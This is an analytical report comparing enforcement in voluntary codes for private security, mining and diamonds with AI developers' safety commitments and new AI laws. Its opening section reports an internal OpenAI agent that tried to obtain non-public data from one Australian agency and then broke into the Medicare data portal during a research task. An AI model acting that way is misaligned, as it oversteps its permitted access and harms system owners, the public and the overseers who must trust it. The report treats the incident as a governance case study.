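In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, to study spending on medicine. Before the break-in, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

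| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
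| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI says it discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, so the 54 days it took to find the breach are easier to excuse than the 29 more it took to report it. It sent the report to an inbox for security tips from the public. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and the Australian government took another week to tell its own senior officials. But 83 of the 97 days had passed before OpenAI told anyone in the government.

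Once Australia knew about the breach, it could secure the portal and investigate. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "unacceptable" and ordered an urgent review. The government also sought advice on whether to refer the case to the police. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of his disappointment, and the incident may have affected three other government systems, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). A small clinic whose server an agent had entered would have struggled to get Altman's attention.

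But no independent body oversees OpenAI's voluntary promises, so the government could not take the case to one. When someone complains about an ICoCA member, the member must supply relevant information in good faith. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but its joint commitments gave Australia no procedure for demanding them. OpenAI said its own review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. The government also said it had no evidence of access to personal information, but it was still investigating.

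The parents in the ICoCA example knew at once that a guard had shot their son, but Australia did not know it had a complaint until OpenAI wrote to it. Even a good complaints body could not have helped during those 83 days. Complaints about this kind of harm would first require a deadline for companies to notify the people affected. Much of the timeline became public only in November, when the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament at the request of Senator Fatima Payman.

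## Sanctions, suspensions and departures

Ending a membership is usually the heaviest penalty a voluntary code has. But members also leave for reasons unrelated to punishment, so a count of departures can mix five different things:

- **Expulsion.** The scheme ends a membership because the member broke the rules.
- **Suspension.** The member loses some or all of its rights for a time and can get them back.
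- **Lapse.** Membership ends because the member did not pay its fees or file a report.
- **Resignation in protest.** A member, usually an NGO, leaves publicly because it thinks the scheme is too weak.
- **Quiet withdrawal.** A company leaves because membership costs more than it brings in.

Ten departures in a year would suggest that somebody enforces the rules if the members were expelled, but members who withdrew quietly might have left only because clients had stopped asking for membership.

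### How many companies leave ICoCA

ICoCA's annual reports give the number of companies at the end of October and the number that joined during the year, but no total for those that left. Subtraction supplies it:

$$\text{exit rate} = \frac{\text{members at start} + \text{joiners} - \text{members at end}}{\text{members at start}}$$

ICoCA started the year to October 2025 with 157 companies, admitted 34 and finished with 177, so 14 left, or 8.9% of the original 157. The table shows the same calculation using counts from ICoCA's *2019-2020 Annual Report* (2020), *2020-2021 Annual Report* (2021), *2021-2022 Annual Report* (2022), *2023 Annual Report* (2023) and two latest reports.

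| Year to 31 October | Companies at start | Joined | Companies at end | Left | Exit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 94 | 15 | 101 | 8 | 8.5% |
| 2022 | 101 | 18 | 108 | 11 | 10.9% |
| 2023 | 108 | 29 | 127 | 10 | 9.3% |
| 2024 | 127 | 30 | 157 | 0 | 0.0% |
| 2025 | 157 | 34 | 177 | 14 | 8.9% |

Over the five years, 43 companies left, or about 7% of the membership a year. The zero for 2024 looks odd beside the other figures. It may be correct, or ICoCA may have recorded some of that year's departures a few weeks late, in 2025. The average for 2024 and 2025 is 4.9% a year.

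The formula counts a company that merged or went bankrupt the same as one that resigned. Human Rights Watch named seven companies that joined the Voluntary Principles at the start. Within a year or so, Chevron had merged with Texaco and Enron had collapsed, so two of the seven were gone for reasons unrelated to human rights.

### Missed paperwork and lost votes

Very few of the companies that left ICoCA were expelled. Its reports for 2023 and 2025 list no terminations, although 24 companies left in those two years. In 2021 it terminated the membership of three companies because they had not filed their yearly self-assessments.

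The largest group of companies left in 2020. ICoCA's report for that year lists 12 terminations in one place, 11 of them for missing self-assessments, but elsewhere it lists seven for that reason. The membership count suggests that all the companies that failed to file soon left. ICoCA sent the self-assessment form to 105 companies in July, 94 returned it, and ICoCA had 94 member companies at the end of October.

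ICoCA does not attribute any of these terminations to violence by guards, though it has the power to expel companies for that. According to ICoCA's (2024) Board minutes, a company can lose its membership if it cannot or will not remedy a human rights violation, but companies usually work with ICoCA's staff to put things right. There is a good argument for patience. An expelled company may lose contracts that require membership, but ICoCA also stops monitoring it, and anyone its guards hurt afterwards can no longer complain to ICoCA. However, companies may stop believing in a penalty that nobody has seen ICoCA use.

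The exit rate also excludes companies that stayed but moved to a lower tier. ICoCA created the non-voting affiliate tier in November 2019 and had six affiliates a year later. Nine companies joined as affiliates over the following year, which would make 15, but the figure in the report for October 2021 is 34. At least 19 companies must therefore have moved there from another tier. Most were presumably transitional members, whose number fell from 59 to 22 in the same year. Many of them had a certification deadline at the end of 2020, and 23 companies obtained their first certificate that year. The eight companies that left and the 19 that moved total 27, or 29% of the membership at the start.

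Demoting these companies let ICoCA keep monitoring them, which is better for the people living near their guards than ending the monitoring. It also meant that a company could fail to meet the scheme's most demanding requirement and lose only its vote.

### Why the Voluntary Principles have no exit rate

The same exit rate cannot be calculated for the Voluntary Principles. In March 2026 the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *From Global Dialogue to Country-Level Implementation* (2026) gave "over 80" members and observers, and three months later its *Activities Report 2025/26* (2026) gave "over 75". Five members may have left, or the Initiative may have rounded differently. Neither figure separates members from observers. The Initiative announces some new members, such as Endeavour Mining in its *2025 Annual Plenary* (2025), but an exit rate would also require exact totals for two successive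 years.

The annual reports that members file give some idea of how strictly the Initiative enforces its rules. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *2025 Annual Reports* describes them as one of the "core expectations" of full members. The Initiative's *VPSHR in Practice* (2025) drew on 36 reports for 2024, from 26 companies, seven NGOs and three governments. The current membership list has 33 companies, 26 NGOs and 10 governments. The comparison is rough, because some members joined later or were not yet full members, and some reports may have arrived late. Even so, most companies evidently filed, while most NGOs and governments probably did not. At ICoCA, a company that misses its yearly report loses its membership.

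### Four countries the Kimberley Process restricted

Suspension has more force in the Kimberley Process because other participants must refuse a suspended country's rough diamonds. The scheme has suspended a country, or taken a similar step, in four main cases.

| Country | What went wrong | What the scheme did | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republic of Congo | Exports far above anything it could account for | Removed it in July 2004 | Readmitted in November 2007 |
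| Venezuela | Mining went on, but the government stopped certifying stones | Accepted its offer in 2008 to stop trading | 2016 |
| Zimbabwe | Killings and smuggling by soldiers at Marange | Restricted exports from Marange in November 2009 | November 2011 |
| Central African Republic | Rebels seized the capital | Suspended it in May 2013 | Partly from 2016, fully in November 2024 |

The Congolese case was the quickest. The chair removed the country from the list of participants about a month after the review team's visit. The evidence was arithmetic and hard to dispute, and the country was a minor exporter with few allies willing to defend it. Removal also seems to have worked, since the government had to rebuild its controls before it could return.

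NGOs wanted the scheme to expel Venezuela because miners were still digging diamonds and smugglers were taking them over the borders to Brazil and Guyana. The other governments instead let Venezuela suspend its own trade and remain a participant. Venezuela had already stopped issuing certificates, so it gave up little by promising not to export, and the promise did nothing to stop the smugglers.

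Diamonds from the Central African Republic fitted Kimberley's definition of conflict diamonds almost perfectly, because the Séléka rebels who took power in March 2013 had been profiting from the trade. The country's suspension closed the legal market to everyone, including miners with no link to the rebels. United Nations experts estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 carats out of the country in the first year and a half. In 2015 the scheme agreed to allow exports again from areas under government control, and the first such zone resumed exporting the following year. This was fairer to the miners, but buyers now had to trust officials to recognise stones dug a few miles outside a permitted zone.

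### Marange

From 2006, tens of thousands of diggers came to the diamond fields at Marange, in eastern Zimbabwe. In late 2008 the army drove them out, partly by firing from helicopters, and Human Rights Watch estimated that soldiers killed more than 200 people. A Kimberley review team visited in mid-2009 and recommended suspending Zimbabwe for at least six months.

The plenary in Namibia that November did not suspend Zimbabwe. Suspension required consensus, so a few friendly governments could block it, and several neighbouring countries supported Zimbabwe. The participants instead agreed on a work plan that allowed Marange stones to be exported only after a monitor appointed by the scheme had approved them. Zimbabwe's other mines could export as before.

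Abbey Chikane, a South African who had been Kimberley's first chair, took the job. In June 2010 Zimbabwean police arrested Farai Maguwu, a local researcher who had documented abuses at Marange, shortly after he had met Chikane. The authorities jailed Maguwu for more than a month and dropped the case after releasing him. The arrest showed other witnesses that talking to the scheme could be dangerous.

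The governments allowed a few supervised sales in 2010 but could not agree on what to do next. In June 2011 the Congolese chair announced that exports could resume, although the United States, the European Union and others said there was no consensus. The NGOs walked out of the meeting. That November the plenary approved exports from named companies at Marange.

The government whose soldiers had done the killing faced the shortest restriction of the four, and it covered only one area. This was partly because the definition of conflict diamonds excluded violence by a government, which left critics to argue mainly about smuggling. Money probably mattered too. By 2012 Zimbabwe was producing about 12 million carats a year, nearly a tenth of the world's output by volume, and cutters and traders elsewhere wanted the stones.

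The restrictions may still have done some good. They delayed sales and gave the government a reason to fence the fields and keep better records. Killing on the scale of 2008 did not recur, but the army had already driven out most of the diggers by then, so the scheme deserves little credit.

### The watchdogs that left

The two NGOs whose reports had started the campaign both left the scheme. Global Witness resigned in December 2011, a month after the decision on Marange. It also criticised the scheme's handling of Venezuela and Côte d'Ivoire, and said most shoppers still could not tell whether their diamonds had financed violence. Ian Smillie, a campaigner who had helped create the scheme, had already given up on it in 2009. His former organisation, Partnership Africa Canada, changed its name to IMPACT and left in December 2017, arguing that the certificates gave consumers false confidence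 because governments' internal controls could not trace a stone to its source.

The Voluntary Principles lost two prominent members in a similar way. Amnesty International, which had taken part from the beginning, left in 2013. Oxfam America left over the "lack of meaningful progress in independent assurance", according to its statement, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Oxfam leaves Voluntary Principles for Security and Human Rights multi-stakeholder initiative*. Oxfam complained of more than ten years of discussion and wanted outside checks to be a condition of membership, though it praised some member companies for developing their own indicators.

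One argument for leaving is that companies and governments gain credibility from sitting beside well-known critics, and a critic who stays whatever happens gives them that credibility and gets nothing in return. A public resignation removes that credibility and makes the next threat to resign more believable. Leaving also frees staff from long confidential meetings. Global Witness went on investigating Zimbabwe's diamonds and published a report in 2017 on the state's secret interests in the mines.

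The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which removes the people most likely to complain. An NGO outside the Kimberley Process cannot join a review mission or read its confidential report. The smaller local groups that stay have less money and fewer contacts. When Zimbabwe jailed Maguwu, the international NGOs inside the scheme could press for his release in meetings that Zimbabwe had to attend.

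PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that has belonged to the Voluntary Principles since January 2003, chose to stay. It attended the members' strategic retreat in Houston in 2025 and served on the board of the association behind the Initiative. It says it remains fully committed to the Initiative's purpose but describes the current state of affairs as "not good enough" (PAX, 2026). ICoCA has a small example of what an insider can achieve. Its staff told the Board in April 2026 that a conversation one of its civil society directors started at the Voluntary Principles had led a company with observer status to engage more.

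Neither resigning nor staying has won NGOs the main reforms, so it would be unfair to blame the resignations for the lack of change. Fifteen years after Global Witness resigned, Kimberley still has its original definition of conflict diamonds, and members of the Voluntary Principles still review one another. The departures probably informed the public more than they changed the schemes, because a government that wants to sell diamonds loses little when an NGO gives up its seat. Buyers could increase that loss by acting on a resignation, but there is little sign that many did.

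### Which governments were still members in 2026

Governments can also leave, and their departure would matter more because they pay for much of the work. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, but ICoCA was not among them. The holder of the American seat attended the Board meeting on 20 April, according to the minutes in ICoCA's *Q1* (2026).

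Those minutes list ten member governments. Belize joined in late 2025 and Panama in early 2026. The other eight are Australia, Canada, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and Uruguay, the same eight as in October 2025, so no government left in between. Company membership had reached 189. Too few industry directors attended the meeting for the Board to adopt any resolution, so it could not have expelled a company that day.

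A government can remain a member but contribute less. ICoCA thanked the United States for financial contributions every year from 2021 to 2024. In its 2024–25 report, it thanked only Switzerland and the United Kingdom. These acknowledgements are not financial accounts, but they suggest that American funding had stopped or shrunk while the United States remained a member. An exit rate would not capture this change.

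In the year to October 2023, ICoCA's members also voted to stop requiring states to report on how they were carrying out the Montreux Document and the Code, although a company can still lose its membership for failing to file a report. The change was meant to attract more states, and three have joined since.

The evidence that the United States still participates in the Voluntary Principles is indirect. American officials joined the Voluntary Principles Initiative and several of its members on a mission to Mozambique in December 2025. The Initiative is also moving its legal seat from the Netherlands to the United States, as it decided to do at the end of 2024. Both would be surprising if the American government had withdrawn.

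### A chemical industry code that expelled nobody

Much of the argument for sanctions rests on Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code. The industry's trade association launched it in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Every member had to sign. The code eventually contained 106 management practices, and companies assessed their own progress on them.

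King and Lenox tested the chemical industry's code with the US government's Toxics Release Inventory, to which plants must report the toxic chemicals they release. Their data ran from 1987 to 1996, so they could follow companies before and after the code began. Dirtier companies were more likely to take part, as adverse selection would predict. Participants then cleaned up more slowly than other chemical companies, which their dirtier start cannot by itself explain. The industry association had not expelled any company for breaking the code. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to keep up without explicit sanctions.

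Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found a less favorable result in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They studied 1988 to 2001 and did more to account for the fact that members choose to join. On average, plants whose owners took part released about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants whose owners did not.

In a companion study of industrial accidents, the same two researchers found that Responsible Care cut the chance of an accident by roughly two thirds, even though the code had no more sanctions for accidents than for pollution. The results probably differed because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so managers welcomed good advice on preventing one. Air pollution mostly harms people outside the plant. If so, a code without sanctions can still spread useful practices where members already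 want the result, but is weakest where the harm falls on others.

The association changed the programme in 2002. Members now had to have outside auditors certify their management systems, with a first round due by 2007, and had to publish performance figures. The pollution studies cover only the years before this change. They are good evidence that the original code failed to reduce pollution, but neither compares it with a version that had sanctions, so the claim that sanctions would have made it work is an inference.

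### Alleged breaches by AI developers

The White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments, like the original Responsible Care, include no way to remove a company. They also require no fees or annual report, so membership cannot lapse. Being a signatory can mean little. Inflection signed in Seoul two months after Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024. A developer that finds a promise inconvenient can rewrite its framework and remain a signatory, so even if no company ever left, outsiders could not infer that signatories were keeping their promises.

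The best-known complaint concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model to the public on 25 March 2025 without safety documentation. It published a short model card, a document describing a model and its tests, on 16 April and a fuller report at the end of the month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

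Google said it was honouring its commitments. It had described the March version as experimental and said it would publish a card when the model became generally available. That happened in June, so by Google's reading the card was two months early. Under the Seoul text, companies should be open about how they carry out their promises, but it sets no deadline for reporting after a release and does not specify whether an experimental version counts as a release. Critics had the stronger argument on substance, since anyone could use the model in March and it carried the same risks whatever Google called it, but no one had the authority to settle the dispute.

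Google kept its place on the list and faced no penalty. That November, it released Gemini 3 Pro and its safety documentation together. The criticism may have helped, but Google also had a legal reason to be prompt, because the EU's rules for general-purpose models had taken effect in August.

xAI missed a deadline that it had set for itself. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a final version within three months, but the final version came in August. In July it had released Grok 4 without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this publicly, one of the few times that staff at rival developers have tried to enforce a norm. Five days after the release, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August, so the criticism may have had some effect, but the missing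 report evidently did not put off an important customer.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. This was the first dispute to involve a law, because California now requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, and the group said that rating called for protection against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI kept the model on sale, replying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only when a model combined such cyber skills with the ability to work alone over long periods.

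Only California's attorney general can take such a case to court, so the Midas Project could complain but not sue. The dispute still went further than the one over Gemini, because OpenAI had to defend a particular reading of its own text and faced a possible fine, whereas Google could say that it had kept its word.

NGOs have no seats in AI pacts to resign from, so protest resignations come from staff. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Anthropic, a competitor, hired him within weeks. His departure removed a critic from inside OpenAI, much as Hirschman would have predicted.

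Some breaches come to light only because the company reports them. In October 2024 Anthropic said it had fallen short of the letter of its scaling policy a few times in the first year, including once when it finished a set of tests three days late. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible for a three-day delay. No outsider could otherwise have known about the delay, and a company that expected a penalty for every lapse would have had a reason not to disclose it. ICoCA's rule on self-assessments avoids this problem by penalising companies for failing to report, not for what they admit.

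## Pressure from buyers, lenders and the law

Expulsion from a code hurts a company only if someone outside the code cares about membership. A security company that ICoCA expels keeps its guards, vehicles and licences, but it loses its largest client if that client hires only ICoCA members. The client can require membership in its tender without inspecting any of the company's checkpoints itself.

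Governments, clients and banks have put several kinds of pressure on companies to follow the codes for private security, mining and diamonds. AI developers now face versions of some of these pressures.

### Refusing to trade with outsiders

Countries enforce the Kimberley Process through national laws. The American law, the Clean Diamond Trade Act of 2003, bans imports of rough diamonds that have not passed through the scheme. It allows civil fines of up to $10,000 and, for deliberate offences, up to ten years in prison. Customs officers check shipments, and in Antwerp diamond experts work alongside them to examine every parcel that enters or leaves. A trader caught without a certificate can lose the stones, and a country outside the scheme has few lawful buyers left.

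World trade rules generally forbid a government to ban a product from one country while accepting the same product from another. Kimberley's restrictions on trade with non-members might have broken those rules, so the governments that planned to impose them first obtained a waiver from the members of the World Trade Organization. The members granted it in 2003 and have since renewed it.

The threat of losing buyers evidently influences governments, as the Republic of Congo's return to the scheme showed. The trade limits' contribution to the fall in fighting around river diamonds is harder to judge because the limits took effect alongside several other measures.

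In the diamond trade, pressure comes more from importing countries than from the Kimberley Process itself. When the Process's members could not agree on Russian diamonds, the EU and G7 countries banned them from January 2024 under their own sanctions.

### Contracts for guards

In March 2013, six months before ICoCA opened, the security researcher James Cockayne wrote in *Private security's new accountability regime?* that government clients could create "strong incentives for industry participation" in ICoCA by making it a condition of contracts. He thought certification might in time become a market norm.

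The first part of that forecast came true. In August 2013, the US State Department announced that it expected to require membership from companies bidding to protect its diplomats. The Stimson Center lists the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and the United Nations as buyers whose policies require membership in good standing for particular services. ICoCA's factsheet *For Private Security Companies* adds FIFA, GE, Maersk and Philip Morris International as buyers that require or prefer a link with the association, but does not specify which of them require it. A company outside ICoCA can still win a contract with a low enough price if the client only prefers members.

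Under rules from 2015 and 2020, Swiss law requires companies that provide certain security services abroad to report them to the government and, in complex environments, to belong to ICoCA. A section of the foreign ministry oversees this. A company that ignores the rules breaks the law, whereas elsewhere it would only miss a contract. However, few of the world's security companies fall under Swiss law.

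In both arrangements, ICoCA judges the company, and the buyer or the ministry only has to check whether the company is still a member. ICoCA cannot impose fines, but it can end a company's membership, which can cost the company a contract worth far more than a fine.

Nobody has published a count of ICoCA's members before and after a buyer added a contract clause requiring membership. Members are concentrated in Iraq, where Western governments have bought a lot of protection, which suggests that buyers' demands increased membership. But most of the 700 companies that had signed the Code did not join, even though the State Department had made its announcement the month before ICoCA opened. One reason may be that the US Defense Department, a very large buyer, asks for certification to PSC.1 or ISO 18788 but does not require ICoCA membership, so a company can satisfy it without accepting ICoCA's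 monitoring or complaints procedure. A researcher could test the effect of demand by listing the bidders for a contract before and after the buyer added the clause, and checking when each one joined.

Critics often object that the demand comes from a handful of Western governments. Every public buyer on the Stimson Center's list is a Western government, except the United Nations. A Russian company that works for an African president will never see such a clause. The system also depends heavily on a few officials in Washington and London. If the State Department dropped its requirement, many members would lose their main commercial reason to pay dues.

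ICoCA would like oil and mining companies to become buyers of this kind. It urges them, on its page about the Voluntary Principles, to hire only its members or affiliates, ideally certified ones, saying this would turn their own commitments "into something verifiable". ICoCA would benefit, but the idea is still good because the Voluntary Principles have no certification of their own and a mining company could write the requirement into its next contract. However, as at North Mara, a certificate for the private guards would not cover the police outside the mine's fence.

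### What lenders ask of a mine

A new mine can cost billions of dollars, and much of the money is usually borrowed. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to companies, attaches performance standards to its loans. The fourth standard requires borrowers that use guards to assess the risks the guards pose, make reasonable inquiries into their past conduct, train them and look into credible allegations of abuse. IFC's guidance on the standard refers borrowers to the Voluntary Principles.

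The lenders' version is stricter than the code in that it requires a borrower to give neighbours a way to complain about its guards. The Voluntary Principles Initiative did not require this of its own members until January 2026.

IFC's standards reach well beyond its own loans. More than 120 banks have adopted the Equator Principles, which apply the standards to large projects in most developing countries. The loan agreement sets out the borrower's duties, and for the riskiest projects an outside consultant verifies the borrower's reports. If a borrower breaks these terms, the bank first works with it on a remedy and, if that fails, can declare a default. This penalty is severe in principle, but banks have good reasons to be patient, because they may lose their own money if they call in a loan to a half-built mine. Four of the largest American banks left the Equator Principles in early 2024.

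A loan in Honduras shows how a lender's checks can fail. IFC agreed in 2009 to lend $30 million to Dinant, a palm oil company in the middle of a violent land conflict, and paid out half that November. IFC's watchdog later recorded allegations linking 40 killings to Dinant's land or guards, which the company denied. In an audit released in January 2014, the watchdog found that IFC had not responded properly to the danger or made sure that Dinant investigated the allegations. IFC held back the second half of the loan, and Dinant agreed to adopt the Voluntary Principles.

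The lender got a company to accept the code, but only after the deaths and a public scandal. A bank has the most influence before it pays out the money, and this one used its influence late.

### Due diligence law after the EU's amendments

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, passed in 2024, could put more lasting pressure on companies that hire guards. It requires large companies to look for human rights abuses in their own operations, their subsidiaries and their business partners, and to act on what they find. But the EU weakened it considerably in early 2026, before it applied to any company.

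| | As passed in 2024 | After the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
| Duties begin | From 2027, in stages | July 2029 |
| Ceiling on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Victims' right to sue | Common EU rule | Left to national law |

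National authorities will check compliance with the directive. ICoCA tells companies and investors that hiring its members supports compliance. This is plausible, since a certificate is some evidence that a company chose its guards with care. But under the directive, codes and outside verification are only aids, and the company remains responsible. An oil company could not answer a question about a shooting by producing its contractor's certificate. For now, the directive mainly gives very large companies a reason to prepare. Many of the mid-sized mining companies that stay out of the Voluntary Principles will probably fall below the new threshold.

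### Laws that punish a broken promise

AI laws can strengthen a developer's promises in two ways. A law can let developers decide what to promise and penalize them for breaking those promises, or it can set requirements for every developer, including those that have promised nothing.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly takes the first approach. Under the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets its danger thresholds, secures its model weights and uses outside assessors. The law does not set the thresholds itself or specify when a developer must stop.

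California's law makes existing promises harder to break, but it does little to stop a developer from promising less. Suppose one developer promises to delay any model that gives real help with a biological weapon, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both then release such a model, only the first has clearly broken the law. Either developer could also have weakened its framework beforehand, as long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days.

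Some parts of SB 53 set minimum duties. A developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. But that term mostly covers deaths, injuries or harm from a catastrophe, and cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of one. OpenAI's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal probably would not have counted, and if it had, the report would have gone to California, not Australia.

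New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of this but is stricter in some details (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California requires it only to describe how it "approaches" them. It must report a critical incident within 72 hours. It also may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The regulator can add reporting requirements later, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

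Both states lowered their maximum penalties before the final text of their laws. California's fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York made the same cut for first violations and lowered the maximum for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. In both states, only the attorney general can seek these penalties.

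### A law that sets the content

The EU's AI Act takes the second approach. It requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A code of practice explains these duties in more detail, but they apply even to a developer that has never signed it or published a framework.

The European Commission accepts the code as a way to show compliance, and it rewards signing in other ways too. It has said it will mainly check whether signatories keep to the code, and that other companies may receive more requests for information. It must also take commitments under the code into account when setting fines. A company that refuses to sign therefore loses convenience and some goodwill.

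| Rule | Who decides what the developer must do | Who enforces it | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Mostly the developer | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Mostly the developer | Attorney general, with a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act | The law, with detail in the code | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

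California counts a company as large only if its annual revenue is more than $500 million, so one maximum fine there is less than 0.2% of a large company's revenue. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $1 million (0.01% of revenue) in California and $300 million in Europe. California could fine the company for each of several violations, but it would take 300 maximum fines to reach the European figure.

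American state laws may not last either. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 against what the administration sees as a patchwork of state rules, and Wiley describes New York's law as being in tension with that policy.

### California goes to court

In September 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog that had complained about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, made a second allegation, that OpenAI had broken its commitment to publish risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, with its latest releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This is a promising kind of case for a law like SB 53, because it is much easier to prove that a document is missing than that a safeguard is inadequate.

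California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was meanwhile investigating an incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes it as part of a wider inquiry into incidents involving the company's models. None of the voluntary AI agreements gives anyone a comparable power to demand information.

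California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 15 November. The complaint alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Bonta also calls the company a "public nuisance", according to the headline of Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is a very old legal idea about harm to the community at large and does not depend on what a company promised, whereas the deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public. If the deception claim succeeds, developers will have to treat every public statement about safety as possible evidence against them in court, including statements in voluntary agreements that carry no penalties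 of their own.

No court has ruled on these claims, and they may fail. But they show that a prosecutor with general powers can matter more than an AI-specific law with a $1 million limit.

### Washington as reviewer and customer

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asks for 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order forbids agencies to turn this into a licence or any other compulsory approval.

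The order does not penalize developers that decline to take part. PPC Land (2026) quotes the consultant Craig McDonogh, who expects companies that already test carefully to take part and collect the government's endorsement, while less careful ones decline. The companies that most need review would then stay out. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations is more hopeful about American developers and thinks they will probably take part to head off stricter rules. Both could be right, since Ferren is describing the leading American companies and McDonogh is worried about the others.

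The government could do for AI what the State Department did for private security and refuse to buy from a developer that has broken its safety framework. But a powerful buyer can evidently also punish a company for keeping a promise, which is a risk for any plan that relies on public contracts. The government's best-known dispute over buying AI was with Anthropic, whose usage policy barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. When Anthropic refused to remove those limits in February 2026, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk to national security. A federal judge blocked the designation in March as retaliation for protected speech.

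So far, many insurers have been more interested in avoiding AI risk than in taking on the role that lenders have in mining. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude claims about generative AI from general liability policies. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, offers cover for AI agents that pass an audit against its own standard. The audit requirement resembles a bank's loan conditions, but it is aimed at everyday failures such as a leak of customer data, not at the catastrophes that safety frameworks address.

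### Why rivals cannot simply punish one another

Kimberley's members enforce their rules by refusing to trade. AI companies could try something similar. For example, the large cloud companies might agree to stop renting computers to any developer that broke its safety framework. This would be legally risky in the United States, because competitors who jointly refuse to deal with someone may be taking part in an illegal boycott under antitrust law.

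Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that barred its members from competing on price. The society had argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court held that antitrust law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous. Rivals may still set technical standards together, within limits, so an agreement between AI developers on how to test models is much safer legally than an agreement to build them more slowly.

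By the summer of 2026 many people in the industry wanted the second kind. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international system able to slow development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summed up the problem: no company could risk slowing down alone. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX's AI business and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day.

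Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four developers in a federal court in California. They argue that the exchange amounted to an agreement to slow progress, which would leave customers with a worse product for their money. They object to what they call "collective restraint". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

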